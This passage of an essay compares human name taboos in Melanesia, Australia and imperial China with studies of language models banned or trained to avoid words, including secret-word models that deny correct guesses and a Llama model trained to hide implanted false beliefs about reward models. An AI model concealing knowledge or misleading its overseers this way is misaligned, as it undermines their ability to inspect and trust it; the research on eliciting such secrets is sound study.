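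The linguist Don Ringe disputes the Germanic part of this story. He accepts that "the brown one" makes sense as a name, but objects that nobody can find a word for "brown" with the right form in the ancestral language. He instead derives "bear" from a word meaning "wild animal".

His etymology would still be compatible with a taboo, since a hunter who says "the animal" instead of the bear's name is using a broader word, much as Jalnguy speakers did. But a general word can also narrow without any taboo, as happened with English "deer", which once meant any animal. If Ringe is right, the Germanic word is therefore weaker evidence of avoidance than "honey-eater", which looks much more like a deliberate description. In both cases the taboo is inferred from vocabulary, since no one recorded how speakers of early Germanic or Slavic behaved around bears.

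Fieldworkers and travellers have recorded similar taboos directly. Simons found special vocabularies for hunting, fishing, harvesting, mining or naming animals in 24 of his 75 languages. The Karo-Batak of Sumatra never said "tiger" in the forest, and used a flattering or indirect phrase to appease the animal. In Java, people avoided certain words at night, calling a snake a "tree root" and a venomous centipede a "red ant". The Semai of the Malay Peninsula, whose language belongs to a different family, had two kinds of substitute for animal names. One made fun of the animal's looks or behaviour, and the other used an association so obscure that the animal would not realise anyone was talking about it.

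Semai speakers use obscure names to tell a companion that a tiger is nearby without the tiger understanding. The companion can recover the meaning and the tiger can't only because the people share knowledge that they believe the animal lacks. They can still talk about tigers despite the ban on the tiger's name, but they have a reason to be unclear that the Tahitians who renamed the stars did not have.

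### When quoting a name counts as using it

People can normally mention a word without using it. Someone who says "I promise" to a friend makes a promise, but someone who quotes another person saying it does not. Philosophers call verbs like "promise" explicit performatives, because saying them in the right circumstances performs the act they describe. By contrast, Luke Fleming argues in *Undecontextualizable* that the effect of curse words and tabooed names is so hard to separate from the words that speakers can cancel it "only with the greatest of metalinguistic labor", meaning they must work hard to make clear that they are only talking about the word.

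Under a strict name taboo, even the sentence "I would never call my mother-in-law Ikio" is an offence, because it contains the name.

Simons came across this problem when his colleague Richard Buchan was recording basic vocabulary in the dialects of Santa Cruz. When Buchan returned to check one item, he got a completely different answer, and bystanders explained that the man he was asking could not say that word. The ban applied even though the man was only supplying a word for a list, not addressing an in-law. In 1981 a customary court on Malaita fined Simons $10 because he had inadvertently put the name of someone's sacred ancestor in a book for teaching people to read.

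The Chinese government executed the scholar Wang Xihou in 1777 after he wrote an emperor's name in his dictionary without leaving out a stroke. Writing a reference work about characters did not excuse him. He had also criticised the dictionary named after the Kangxi Emperor, so the name may not have been his only offence.

Such a strict rule is hard to communicate, because people had to learn the emperor's name from someone before they could avoid it. In 435, envoys from the Korean kingdom of Goguryeo formally asked the Northern Wei court for a list of the emperors' names so that they would not use one by accident, and the emperor agreed. Among the Chrau of Vietnam, people filling in government forms liked to bring someone along to say their parents' names for them. This works when the ban applies only to particular speakers.

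Bans given to language models in a prompt have the same awkward feature, because a prompt that forbids goblins normally contains the word "goblins". The scoring of such a ban also depends on whether mentioning the word counts as using it. A search for the forbidden string counts "I can't discuss goblins" as a violation, as a strict name taboo would, but a person might well accept the sentence as an explanation of the rule. Under the stricter interpretation, a model that refuses to discuss a subject has to leave it unnamed or describe it in other words.

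### How much vocabulary taboos replace

If enough people avoid a word for long enough, the next generation may never learn it. Many words could be lost this way because so many names are ordinary words. Simons went through a list of about 100 basic words with a man on Santa Cruz, who knew of personal names containing 46 per cent of them. A 65-year-old speaker of To'abaita, a language of Malaita, knew of names containing 59 per cent. These are the shares of words that could become taboo for somebody. Keesing found a much smaller share, 17 per cent, under full or partial restriction in the Kwaio area.

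Several languages seem to have changed unusually fast. In Muyuw, spoken on Woodlark Island in Papua New Guinea, the linguist David Lithgow found that 19 per cent of basic vocabulary had changed in 50 years. Speakers had replaced 13 per cent outright and altered the sounds of the other 6 per cent. He cited taboos on the names of dead relatives and in-laws, among other causes.

Ann Chowning, in *Rapid Lexical Change and Aberrant Melanesian Languages* (1985), makes a similar case for Sengseng and its neighbours on the island of New Britain. She thinks these languages are Austronesian, though they share so few words with the rest of the family that several linguists doubted it. Their pronouns, possessive endings and a causative prefix look Austronesian, as do basic words such as *num*, "drink", and *mata-*, "eye". She thinks name taboos were replacing words when she worked there and may have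 done so in the past. She points out that Lithgow's evidence includes influence from a mission language, so taboo cannot account for all the change in Muyuw.

However, the amount of change is easy to overestimate, because a word can fall out of use without disappearing. After the Tahitian king died, the old words came back. Among the Gudang of Cape York in Australia, people immediately dropped an ordinary word that resembled a dead person's name, but the word was likely to return gradually. On Malaita, Simons found that for 53 per cent of the items in his list that had changed, the language had gained a second word while keeping the first. A researcher who writes down only one answer for each meaning will miss the older word and conclude that the language has lost it.

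The error can greatly distort the apparent history of a language. One old method of dating the split between two languages assumes that each keeps a fixed fraction $r$ of its basic vocabulary every thousand years. After $t$ thousand years, the fraction they still share is

$$c = r^{2t}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad t = \frac{\ln c}{2 \ln r}$$

The exponent has a 2 because both languages lose words independently. Simons used $r = 0.805$. The first answers that speakers gave in 'Are'are and Sa'a, two languages of southern Malaita, matched on 57 per cent of the list, which implies a split about 1,300 years ago. When he also counted synonyms listed in the 'Are'are dictionary, the figure rose to 79 per cent and the implied split moved to about 500 years ago. The method is unreliable, but the example shows how much apparent turnover can come from words that people still know.

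Dixon thought that taboos on the names of the dead had replaced so much Australian vocabulary that they made it harder to reconstruct how the languages were related. Others dispute this, including Alpher and Nash (1999) in *Lexical replacement and cognate equilibrium in Australia*. *Lexical change in pre-colonial Australia* (2011) provides some indirect evidence. It argues that borrowing between languages was not pervasive there, even though many people were multilingual and married into other language groups. If taboo had regularly made speakers adopt a neighbour's word permanently, borrowing should have been common. But speakers could also have used synonyms or new compounds, so a low rate of borrowing doesn't rule out a large effect of taboo on vocabulary.

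Taboo probably speeds up language change in some places, especially small communities where one death affects nearly everyone. Chowning notes that name taboos occur worldwide, including in imperial China, so a name taboo alone cannot be enough to transform a language. The return of old words also matters for the comparison with models, because it shows that someone who stops saying a word during mourning has not forgotten it. The word's absence from a recording is therefore weak evidence of what the speaker knows.

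### What people can still talk about

A taboo on a form seldom stops people from discussing the subject. Tahitians could still talk about stars, and a man on Santa Cruz could still point out a bird to his children. Speakers could use any replacement that did not contain the forbidden sound, so they had no reason to make it vague.

Speakers become less specific when they want to keep someone or something from learning what they are talking about. Simons's survey includes examples from Borneo. When Tatana hunters spot game, they shout that there is *ra ramu* over there, a term for any wild animal. A Labuk Kadazan speaker who has to say where he is going may say he is off to collect rattan when he is going hunting, or for a walk when he is going fishing. He also avoids naming weapons, animals or fishing gear, because the game might hear and hide.

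The other hunters still learn from the shout that an animal is nearby, and they can look where the speaker is pointing. But a stranger would take the answer about rattan literally and learn nothing about the hunt, so that answer resembles denial in the kitchen example. A neighbour who knows the custom may well guess the truth, particularly if the man is carrying a spear.

On Rossel Island, off the eastern tip of New Guinea, each sacred place had its own forbidden words, such as the names of the god who lived there and of the god's attributes. Anywhere near the place, people referred to the god only indirectly. Guugu Yimidhirr men did not mention sex to their in-laws at all. These are individual reports, and nobody has counted how often speakers under each kind of ban chose a precise replacement, a vague one or silence. The reports suggest that a ban on a form mainly changes the wording, whereas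 a ban on referring to the thing pushes speakers towards vaguer descriptions or silence.

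## Bans given as instructions: slips, hints and conspicuous absence

Someone forbidden to say "Paris" can still call it "the city on the Seine". A language model can do this too, but when a prompt forbids the word, the model sometimes answers "Paris" anyway. Even when it avoids the word, the rest of its text may still point readers to the concept. Most experiments on these failures put the ban in the prompt, so the results may not apply to models fine-tuned to withhold a word.

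### When the forbidden word slips out

In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, Rana (2026) measured how often Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, used a word its prompt had just forbidden. Each of 2,500 questions had one obvious answer. Some were idioms with a word missing, such as "Spill the ___", and others asked for facts such as the capital of France. The prompt required exactly one English word and forbade the obvious one. Rana sampled 16 answers to each question, 40,000 in all, and counted every answer that contained the forbidden word as a slip.

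Some words are harder to avoid than others. Rana defines semantic pressure, $P_0$, as the probability that the model would begin its answer with the word if nobody had forbidden it:

$$P_0 = \sum_{v} P(v \mid \text{prompt}) \cdot P(\text{the word ends} \mid \text{prompt}, v)$$

The sum runs over the ways of writing the word, such as "Paris", "paris" and "PARIS". The second factor makes sure that "Parisian" does not count. Across all the answers, the probability $p$ of a slip rose with pressure along this curve:

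$$p = \sigma(-2.95 + 2.76\,P_0), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

If the model would have used the word 10 per cent of the time, then $P_0 = 0.1$, the expression in brackets is −2.674, and $p$ is about 6 per cent. If it would have used the word 90 per cent of the time, the expression is −0.466 and $p$ is about 39 per cent. Even when the model would otherwise be certain to use the word ($P_0 = 1$), the curve reaches only 45 per cent, so on average the instruction works more often than it fails.

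The real answers followed the curve only roughly. Slips made up 5 per cent of answers at pressures below 0.2 and 44 per cent at 0.8 or above, but the rate stayed at 21 or 22 per cent between 0.4 and 0.8. Questions with the same pressure also differed widely, so pressure predicts the average slip rate much better than the outcome of any one question.

The one-word limit probably made slips more common than in ordinary writing, because it ruled out "the city on the Seine" and every other circumlocution. The man on Santa Cruz who could not say a word from Richard Buchan's list was in a similar position, but he already had a replacement. Qwen had to produce one on the spot, and almost no single word can replace "Paris".

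### Where the suppression fails

Rana then compared $P_0$ with $P_1$, the probability of the same word once the prompt forbade it. A question counted as a failure here if the model's answer, generated without random sampling, contained the forbidden word, which happened for 624 of the 2,500 questions. At pressures of 0.8 or more, the instruction lowered the word's probability by an average of 0.90 in successes and 0.19 in failures.

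Part of that gap follows from the definition, since a question can hardly fail unless the forbidden word keeps a high probability. In the failures at pressures below 0.2, the instruction raised the word's probability by 0.41 on average. Rana interprets this as priming, in which mentioning the word in the instruction makes the model more likely to produce it. But a word that starts below 0.2 can rarely become the model's chosen answer without gaining probability, so an increase is expected in these failures. The fact that 62 of the 1,004 low-pressure questions failed at all is more telling than the increase.

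The instruction primed the word, raising its probability, in 27 per cent of failures, compared with 13 per cent of successes. More often, it lowered the probability but not by enough, with a drop of more than 0.1 in 40 per cent of failures. In the remaining failures it made little difference.

Qwen processes text through 28 layers, numbered 0 to 27, each of which adjusts the result of the one before. Rana estimated what the model would have answered if it had stopped at each layer. The forbidden word's probability stayed near zero until layer 22. On high-pressure questions without the ban, it then climbed to 0.93 or 0.94, both for questions where the model succeeded under the ban and for those where it failed. With the ban, the probability ended at 0.22 in successes and 0.86 in failures.

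Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from elsewhere in the text, and a feed-forward part, which processes each position separately. At the last layer, the feed-forward part raised the forbidden word's score and attention lowered it.

| High-pressure questions under the ban | Feed-forward part | Attention part | Combined effect on the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successes | +9.7 | −1.2 | +8.5 |
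| Failures | +12.4 | −0.8 | +11.6 |

Under softmax, the difference of about 3.2 between the groups makes the forbidden word roughly 24 times as likely relative to any word whose score stays the same.

To test whether the late layers cause the outcome, Rana ran 250 questions with the ban and replaced the internal state at one layer with the state from a run without the ban. Replacements up to layer 17 had no effect. When the model had avoided the forbidden word, the replacement at layer 27 raised the word's probability by 0.38, undoing much of the ban. When the model had said the word, replacements at the late layers lowered its probability by up to 0.15, so the ban's effect on those layers had made the word more likely.

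The model attended more to "Paris" than to "Do not" in 90 per cent of failures and 93 per cent of successes, so this imbalance alone does not explain the slips. Rana added this comparison in a corrected version of the paper. Rana suggests forbidding a category ("Do not mention any cities") so that the prompt never names the word, but did not test this.

### The comparison with white bears

Rana's low-pressure failures resemble a famous finding about people. In *Paradoxical Effects of Thought Suppression*, Wegner, Schneider and colleagues (1987) asked 34 students to say aloud whatever came into their heads. Half of them spent five minutes trying not to think of a white bear, and rang a bell whenever they did. They averaged about six bear thoughts, counting both bell rings and spoken mentions. When they then spent five minutes trying to think of the bear, they averaged 22, compared with 16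 for students who had to think of it from the start. Psychologists call this surge ironic rebound.

The rebound has replicated poorly. Niczyporuk (2025), in *The effectiveness and adaptiveness of suppressing unwanted thoughts*, reports that 18 to 46 per cent of the results in earlier meta-analyses were in the opposite direction. In one of those meta-analyses, *Ironic Effects of Thought Suppression* (Wang, Hagger and Chatzisarantis, 2020), the rebound was no longer statistically significant after correction for bias in small studies. *Improving mental health by training the suppression of unwanted thoughts* found no rebound three months after people had practised suppressing their fears. People usually do think of something less while they are trying not to, unless another task is taxing their attention.

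In *Don't Think of the White Bear*, Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025) tested nine open models, from GPT-2 Small to GPT-OSS-20B, for rebound. Each of their 5,000 prompts gave a topic, forbade a related word and then added up to 1,024 tokens of filler. One prompt about farm animals forbade "sheep" and followed with filler about cows and pigs. They measured how likely the forbidden word was to come next. In most of the models, it was more likely soon after the instruction than after the longest fillers, and filler on the same topic had the strongest effect. GPT-OSS-20B showed little or no rebound.

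These results do not establish that the ban backfired. The word "sheep" had just appeared in the prompt, and a recently mentioned word could well stay likely for a while whether or not anyone forbids it. The control prompts left out the whole instruction, including the word. Separating the two effects would have required prompts that mention sheep without forbidding them.

The human and model effects are also less alike than their shared name suggests. Wegner's students showed the surge after the ban had ended, whereas the models showed it while the ban was still in force. A closer human counterpart would be thinking about the bear more during suppression, which people mostly do not do. *Reconsidering thought suppression and ironic processing* adds that "try not to think" is ambiguous, since a student might block out all thoughts, think of a pink elephant or daydream about dinner. A ban on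 producing a word is clearer and much closer to a name taboo.

The two studies of models also disagree about where in the model the problem starts. In Llama 3 8B, Mann and colleagues traced most of the rebound to 15 or 20 attention heads (small components of the attention mechanism), mainly in the middle layers. Rana found the decisive difference in the last six layers of Qwen. Both could be right, since the models and tasks differed.

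### Hints in stories that never use the word

In the story experiment by Holtzman and West, the model never wrote the secret word. The prompt barred the model from mentioning the word, referring to it or hinting at it, but allowed five to eight paragraphs on any subject.

Some of the stories nevertheless made the word easy to guess. When the word was "violin", Claude Sonnet 4.6 used a plain circumlocution, describing a slender wooden instrument with strings and a bow. When it was "lighthouse", Claude Opus 4.6 described an old man climbing a spiral staircase and polishing a great lens. A guesser named both words on the first try. For "cactus", Opus wrote about a woman who returned to Arizona and found a greenhouse full of succulents, and the guesser needed nine tries. Across seven models, guessers named the exact word in 45 of 210 attempts.

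In the forced-choice test, where chance is 50 per cent, the guesser matched the word to the right story 64 to 79 per cent of the time for five of the models. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored slightly below chance. For GPT-5.4, which scored 42 per cent, the guesser was always right about "entropy" and always wrong about "bracket", so the stories held more information than the average suggests.

By default, each model read its own stories, so it might have recognised habits that other readers would miss. But Opus identified DeepSeek V3.2's stories 87 per cent of the time, compared with 78 per cent for DeepSeek itself, so other readers must be able to find the hints in the text. Both outside readers scored at or slightly below chance on GPT-5.4's stories.

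The instruction did reduce the hints. When the prompt contained only "Your word is 'X'", without a request for secrecy, four of the five models in this comparison scored 97 to 100 per cent. The ban lowered the scores of Llama 4, DeepSeek and Sonnet by 20 to 27 points. Opus scored 78 per cent with or without it. The leakage thus seems to come mainly from the presence of the word in the prompt, and the ban removes only some of it. A white-bear effect in the strong sense would require more leakage with the ban than without.

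Holtzman and West suggest that writing a story requires many choices of setting, character and image for which the model has several equally good options. When the prompt is short, the secret word is the most distinctive thing that could influence those choices. They illustrate the risk with a financial assistant that is told not to mention its company's shortage of capital, but keeps using phrases such as "running out of money" in a report on something else.

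The sample was small. Each model's 420 trials apparently reuse the same 15 stories, so the significance tests overstate the certainty by treating every trial as independent. But other sets of words gave similar results. With 15 nouns drawn at random from a frequency list, Llama, Opus, DeepSeek and Sonnet still scored 60 to 70 per cent.

People can also reveal information they are trying to withhold. Kaland, Krahmer and Swerts, in *Salient in the mind, salient in prosody*, describe earlier findings that speakers leak information about hidden figures when told to ignore them. In *Increasing speakers' motivation to keep information confidential yields poorer outcomes*, speakers were most likely to reveal confidential information when they had both an instruction and a financial incentive not to.

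### When avoidance gives the word away

A human taboo on a thing has different effects from a taboo on its name, and Holtzman and West similarly widened their ban beyond the word itself. Their stronger instruction was to let nobody guess the word, write about something completely unrelated and avoid every associated theme or image. When the secret word was "patience", Opus wrote about a man who hurls a plate at the wall, drives off at over ninety and smashes up a desk.

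Most models overshot in this way. The guesser picked the story that seemed closest to the word, which was usually the wrong one. Its accuracy fell to 8.8 per cent on GPT-5.4's stories, much further from chance than its 79 per cent on Llama's under the ordinary ban.

The forced-choice test works as a simple communication channel. One bit of information settles which of the two stories goes with the word, and the guesser's answer transmits part of that bit. If the guesser is right with probability $p$, and equally often whichever position the correct story is in, the answer carries

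$$I = 1 + p\log_2 p + (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. At $p = 0.5$ this is zero. At $p = 0.793$ the two negative terms are −0.265 and −0.470, which leaves about 0.26 bits. At $p = 0.088$ they are −0.309 and −0.121, which leaves 0.57.

| Writer | Accuracy, ordinary ban | Bits | Accuracy, ban on all associations | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 | 79.3% | 0.26 | 26.7% | 0.16 |
| Opus 4.6 | 78.1% | 0.24 | 25.0% | 0.19 |
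| DeepSeek V3.2 | 77.6% | 0.23 | 47.5% | 0.00 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 70.5% | 0.12 | 26.0% | 0.17 |
| Grok 4 | 63.9% | 0.06 | 30.3% | 0.12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.6% | 0.01 | 21.0% | 0.26 |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.9% | 0.02 | 8.8% | 0.57 |

By this measure, the stronger instruction reduced leakage in Llama, Opus and especially DeepSeek, whose stories became nearly uninformative, but increased it in the other four models. GPT-5.4, which had leaked almost nothing on average, now leaked more than any other model in the table. Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026), in *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, likewise found that stronger suppression was associated with more leakage across eight models.

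A reader can learn from a guesser that is usually wrong only by knowing to reverse its answers, for instance from earlier tests of the same model with known words. A neighbour who knows the custom of the Labuk Kadazan hunters can make the same correction. Telling the guesser to look for conspicuous absences worked less well. It raised accuracy to 60 per cent for Opus, 70 per cent for Grok and, from 8.8 per cent, to 43 per cent for GPT-5.4. The GPT-5.4 result is so close to chance that the guesses contained almost none of the information they had before.

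Under the stronger instruction, guessers with no particular word in mind named the exact word in only 2 of 210 attempts, down from 45. A story about a man smashing furniture fits "patience" badly, but it fits many other words badly too. The stronger instruction therefore hides the word well from someone who has no idea what it is, but poorly from someone checking a particular guess.

Sometimes an omission is noticeable only when several texts are compared. Under the stronger instruction, Sonnet set 10 or 11 of its 15 stories in a lighthouse, whatever the secret word was, but it set the story whose secret word was "lighthouse" in a hospital waiting room. Nobody reading that story by itself would think of lighthouses, but someone who knew Sonnet's habit could pick it out at once. Historians who date Chinese texts by the characters missing from them also need to know what the writers would normally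 have written.

### What makes the hints stronger or weaker

Short jokes leaked nothing, with scores between 46 and 55 per cent. Opus told the same joke for 11 of the 15 secret words, that scientists don't trust atoms because they make up everything. For the other four, it told the library joke it also used when it had no secret. A fixed text can't leak the secret because the secret doesn't affect it. Jokes with three or four paragraphs of build-up required the models to make more choices, and Sonnet and DeepSeek scored at least 70 per cent on them.

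Length alone does not explain the difference. Five-paragraph essays were nearly as long as the stories, yet four of the five models scored close to chance on them. Only Llama leaked, at 71 per cent, apparently through its choice of topic. When the secret was "violin", for example, it wrote about the power of live music. Accuracy rose for every model, reaching 94 per cent for DeepSeek, when Holtzman and West moved the secret from the system prompt to the user's message.

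Leakage also appeared to grow with model size. Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters showed none, while one with 70 billion reached 84 per cent. Google's Gemma 3 scored 59 per cent at 4 billion parameters and 83 to 84 per cent at 12 and 27 billion. Holtzman and West think larger models keep better track of the prompt and write more varied stories. But if the small models were reading their own stories, as in the main experiment, part of the difference may come from their missing hints that a stronger reader would notice.

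Decoys partly worked. The prompt gave the model a second word to focus on and banned that word too. For Llama, accuracy on the real secret fell to 51 per cent, while the decoy became detectable at 71 per cent. DeepSeek and Opus showed a partial shift, and Sonnet showed none. In 75 attempts at free guessing, the guesser found the real secret 12 times and the decoy 9 times, but never both in one story. In Wegner and colleagues' second experiment, students who had a specific distracting thought to turn to were similarly less preoccupied with the white bear afterwards.

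These findings all concern single English words and creative writing, with models as the readers. Real confidential instructions are longer and more complicated, and so are the prompts around them. Holtzman and West suggest that a longer, richer prompt might mask the secret, because other material would also influence the story.

### Traces inside the model

A banned concept could remain in the model's internal activity even if the text contained no detectable hints of it. Ramnauth and Scassellati looked for such concepts in Llama-3.1-8B by training linear probes, which are simple classifiers that score, from 0 to 1, how clearly the internal activity at one layer indicates a concept.

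Banning the concept had little effect on whether the probe could find it. At layer 4, the probe's average score at the positions of words related to the concept was 0.07 when the prompt didn't mention the concept, 0.87 when the prompt asked the model to include it, and 0.88 when the prompt banned it. At the last layer, the average was 0.87 for the request and 0.85 for the ban.

Much of what the probe detected must have been the words "white bear" themselves, since the prompt "Do not mention white bear" contains them. At layer 0, before the network has done any real processing, the probe already scored 0.80 for both the ban and the request. Detecting the words gives little evidence of what the model did with them.

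Ramnauth and Scassellati tried to address this by describing the forbidden concept instead of naming it, for example as a large white mammal living in arctic regions. Llama's average score was 0.55, compared with 0.14 for prompts without the concept and 0.77 for prompts that requested it. Scores for the three kinds of prompt fell in the same order in Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B. The words "white bear" cannot explain this result, but the description still puts the concept into the prompt. This objection is hard to avoid because any instructed ban has to identify its subject somehow.

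The ban moved the finished text slightly closer to the banned concept. Average similarity in meaning to the concept was 0.285 with the ban and 0.273 with a neutral prompt, an effect size of $d = 0.23$ (the average difference between paired texts divided by the standard deviation of those differences). If the differences follow a bell curve, the text written under the ban would be closer to the concept in about 59 of every 100 pairs, compared with 50 if the ban had no effect. The effect was larger for some concepts, including knives, passwords and self-harm. When the prompt forbade self-harm, the models often wrote about crisis management, safety planning and psychiatric care.

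Forbidding a description instead of a name produced almost the same drift ($d = 0.19$). This is some evidence that Rana's suggestion does not prevent hints, although it may still help against slips.

Ramnauth and Scassellati removed texts that named the concept from their analysis of the bans, which may partly explain why they report no slips. For the direct ban, 375 texts remain, compared with 408 for the neutral prompts. If all 33 missing texts were slips, the instruction failed about 8 per cent of the time.

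A ban on something unrelated, such as flowers, brought the text closer to the concept than a ban on the concept itself did ($d = -0.26$ for the concept's own ban compared with the unrelated one). Perhaps any added prohibition changes the text a little, in which case the drift away from neutral prompts is not specific evidence of a white-bear effect. But 12 per cent of the texts under the unrelated ban named the concept, and including them probably raised the average closeness for that ban. Neither comparison settles whether banning a concept brings the text closer to it.

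### When the model is supposed to hint

In the stories and the kitchen description, every hint counts as a failure. But speakers under a word taboo usually want their listeners to understand them, as do players of the game Taboo. Candussio and colleagues gave models 194 cards from the Italian version and limited each description to 30 words. They also banned words with the same root as a forbidden word.

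The researchers compared an instruction in the prompt with blocking forbidden words and with steering the model's internal activity. The table gives results for descriptions by gemma-3-4b. The results for human guesses also include descriptions by OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, for the methods used with both models.

| Method | Descriptions that obeyed the rules | Target among gemma's ten likeliest guesses | Correct human guesses |
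|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the prompt | 91% | 11% | 23% |
| Blocking forbidden words | 96% | 17% | 38% |
| Altering internal activity | 56% | 21% | 31% |

In the table, "blocking" means that the program backed up whenever a forbidden word appeared, though the human figure may also cover the cruder method of banning tokens in advance. Without any ban, only 34 per cent of gemma's descriptions happened to obey the rules, so the instruction worked well as a ban, but it produced the descriptions that people found hardest to guess. Candussio and colleagues suggest that an instructed model becomes too cautious and gives too little information, while blocking pushes it towards less obvious but more precise paraphrases.

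The higher scores have other possible explanations. Altering the internal activity left 44 per cent of descriptions in breach of the rules, and a forbidden word is often a very good clue. Under blocking, most of the remaining failures were descriptions that used the target word itself, which the prompt never told the models to avoid. This was most common in gpt-oss-20b when it answered without reasoning first, and about 18 per cent of its descriptions failed. The human test was also small, with eight people and 80 cards.

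Reasoning before answering raised the share of cards on which gpt-oss-20b obeyed the rules from 72 to 97 per cent, but it did not make the descriptions consistently easier to guess.

When human players described words spontaneously, 18 per cent of their descriptions broke the rules, nearly always by using a word related to a forbidden one. When they had time to think and write, the figure was under 3 per cent. So the models given an instruction followed the rules about as well as people did. But other players guessed the right word from 85 per cent of the written human descriptions, a far higher share than from any model's descriptions.

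Spontaneous descriptions did even better, perhaps because speakers could adjust their clues during the game while the models had only one attempt, but that cannot explain why the written descriptions succeeded. The models could follow the rules, but they were much worse at finding descriptions that brought the right word to someone else's mind. Jalnguy speakers did this routinely, using a shared vocabulary they had practised with one another for years.

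## Models trained to keep a word back

A ban in the prompt has to identify what is banned, and in the story experiments much of the leakage seemed to come from having the secret word in the prompt. Training can remove that cause, because a model trained to follow the ban can avoid a word that appears nowhere in its context.

The simplest fine-tuning uses example texts and raises the probability of each next token in them. No example has to mention a ban. Suppose that after "So long and thanks for" a model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08, and a training example continues with "the". The usual method then pushes the score of each token $j$ in proportion to

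$$y_j - p_j$$

where $p_j$ is the token's current probability and $y_j$ is 1 for the token in the example and 0 for every other token. The push is +0.67 for "the", −0.44 for "all", −0.15 for "your" and −0.08 for "that". Training therefore pushes an absent word down hardest in the places where the model was most likely to use it. What the model learns to write there instead depends on the examples.

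### A secret word that no example contains

*Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) tests ways of uncovering a model's secret, using models whose secrets are already known. The researchers fine-tuned 20 copies of Gemma 2 9B, a small open model from Google, to play a guessing game. Each copy had its own secret word, such as "moon", "dance" or "smile", drawn from a list of 1,000 common English nouns.

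Another Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, wrote the training conversations, in which a user tries to guess the word from an assistant's hints. The researchers told Gemini never to use the word or variants such as "moons", and to avoid relying on obvious synonyms. Each conversation focused on one of 11 kinds of hint, including the word's origin, what the thing is for, where people find it and what it is not. A program then checked that the word did not appear. The user never guessed correctly, because a correct guess would have put the word into the training text. The model being trained therefore had to infer the word from the hints.

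The finished "moon" model called itself "a solitary traveler in the night sky" and later described growing from a sliver to a full disc and back. The "song" model first used "vocal performance" and later described a piece of music that tells a story. These are circumlocutions because each model changed its description from turn to turn rather than using a fixed replacement.

According to Cywiński and colleagues, the models also learned not to confirm correct guesses, although the assistant in the training conversations rejected only wrong ones. Answering "not quite" to the right word is a denial, as in the kitchen example.

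### How easily the word came out

The researchers made ten attempts on each model with each method. For the two methods that use the model's internals, the table also shows the results when they allowed five candidate words per attempt.

| Method | Models that gave up the word at least once | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for the word | 0% | 0% |
| Trick questions | 17.5% | 2.4% |
| Starting the model's reply, before any hints | 15% | 2% |
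| Starting the model's reply, after three hints | 70% | 57.5% |
| Another model guessing from one hint | 95% | 54.5% |
| Word scores at an inner layer, one candidate | 35% | 16.5% |
| Word scores at an inner layer, five candidates | 75% | 35% |
| Internal features, one candidate | 35% | 12% |
| Internal features, five candidates | 55% | 35% |

The training worked very well at stopping the model from saying the word. The most successful trick questions, which asked for such things as the dictionary headword for the concept, drew it out only 4 per cent of the time. But another model could name the word from a single hint more often than not. Cywiński and colleagues identify this guessing model as Gemma 3 12B in one place and Gemini 2.5 Flash in another, so it is somewhat unclear how capable a model must be to guess the word.

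The researchers began the model's reply with words such as "My secret word is" and let the model finish the sentence. This rarely worked at the beginning of a game, but it succeeded 57.5 per cent of the time after three rounds of hints. Playing the game may activate the secret, or the model may have guessed the word from the three good clues already in the conversation. The outside guesser, which did not know the secret, did about as well with one clue. Giving the same hints to the original Gemma would help to separate the two explanations.

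The first internal method, the logit lens, resembles the layer-by-layer estimate that Rana used to track forbidden words through Qwen. In the "smile" model, the probability of "smile" rose sharply around layers 30 to 37, often just after "a" or "the", where a noun would normally follow, but the model then wrote something else. The second method uses a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits the model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which match recognisable concepts. The researchers had already matched features to the secret words by hand, an advantage that an investigator who didn't know the secret would lack.

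Reading the hints worked better than looking inside the model, which is unsurprising because the training examples were hints. The experiment shows that circumlocution can be trained into a model, and that even a small model can keep describing a thing without naming it. It does not show that a ban causes circumlocution, because the models learned to describe the moon from examples that all described it. Children learned Jalnguy in a similar way, from cousins who already used the replacements around them.

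To test whether the ban alone has this effect, researchers would have to train a model on ordinary text that lacks the word and contains no hints. They could then give it tasks that require the concept and measure how often readers recover it.

### Traces in unrelated text

Fine-tuning a model to hint at a word can change its predictions even when nobody is playing the game. *Diff Mining* looks for such changes by running the model from before fine-tuning and the model from after it on the same ordinary web pages. For each token $v$ and each stretch of text $x$, it subtracts the old score from the new one:

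$$\Delta^v(x) = \ell^v_{\text{after}}(x) - \ell^v_{\text{before}}(x)$$

The method lists the tokens whose scores rose most at each position, then counts how often each token appears across these lists. The recommended settings list the 100 tokens with the biggest increases at each of the first 30 positions in 1,000 texts, or 30,000 positions in all.

For the "smile" model, "selfies" and "photographers" each appeared on the list at 51.8 per cent of positions, "emojis" at 42.7 per cent and "photos" at 32.7 per cent. "Smile" was not among the top 20 tokens. Most of the other top 20 tokens were a dash joined to a common word, such as "—you", which may just reflect the style of the training conversations.

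A different model, which had acquired a preference for cats but was under no ban, had "cats" at the top of its list, with "cat" and "kitten" close behind. This fits the idea that the ban kept one word's score down while training raised the scores of related words. *Diff Mining* describes the taboo word as actively suppressed, but a list of increases cannot establish that, because the score for "smile" may have fallen or may have risen too little to make the top 20. The related words could also have come directly from the hints, since photographs are an obvious way to hint at a smile. Someone who saw only the list would probably guess first that the banned word was "camera".

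The same method also found traces of hidden beliefs in a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. Researchers had taught the model 52 false beliefs about reward models, the systems that score texts during training, and then trained it to conceal them. One belief was that reward models prefer recipes with chocolate in them, even when chocolate is inappropriate. Words connected with at least a third of the beliefs still stood out, including "chocolate" and "Kotlin", a programming language. Colour words appeared when the reference text was multilingual, and one belief concerned colour words in Spanish answers. The training that implanted the beliefs could have produced these traces by itself, but the concealment training did not remove them.

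### A ban that gives way when it has to

Paech and colleagues wanted to remove overused phrases, which is an easier task because a storyteller can do without "voice barely above a whisper". When their program goes back to the start of a banned phrase, it lowers the probability of the first token before sampling again:

$$p_{\text{new}} = p_{\text{old}} \cdot 10^{-10s}$$

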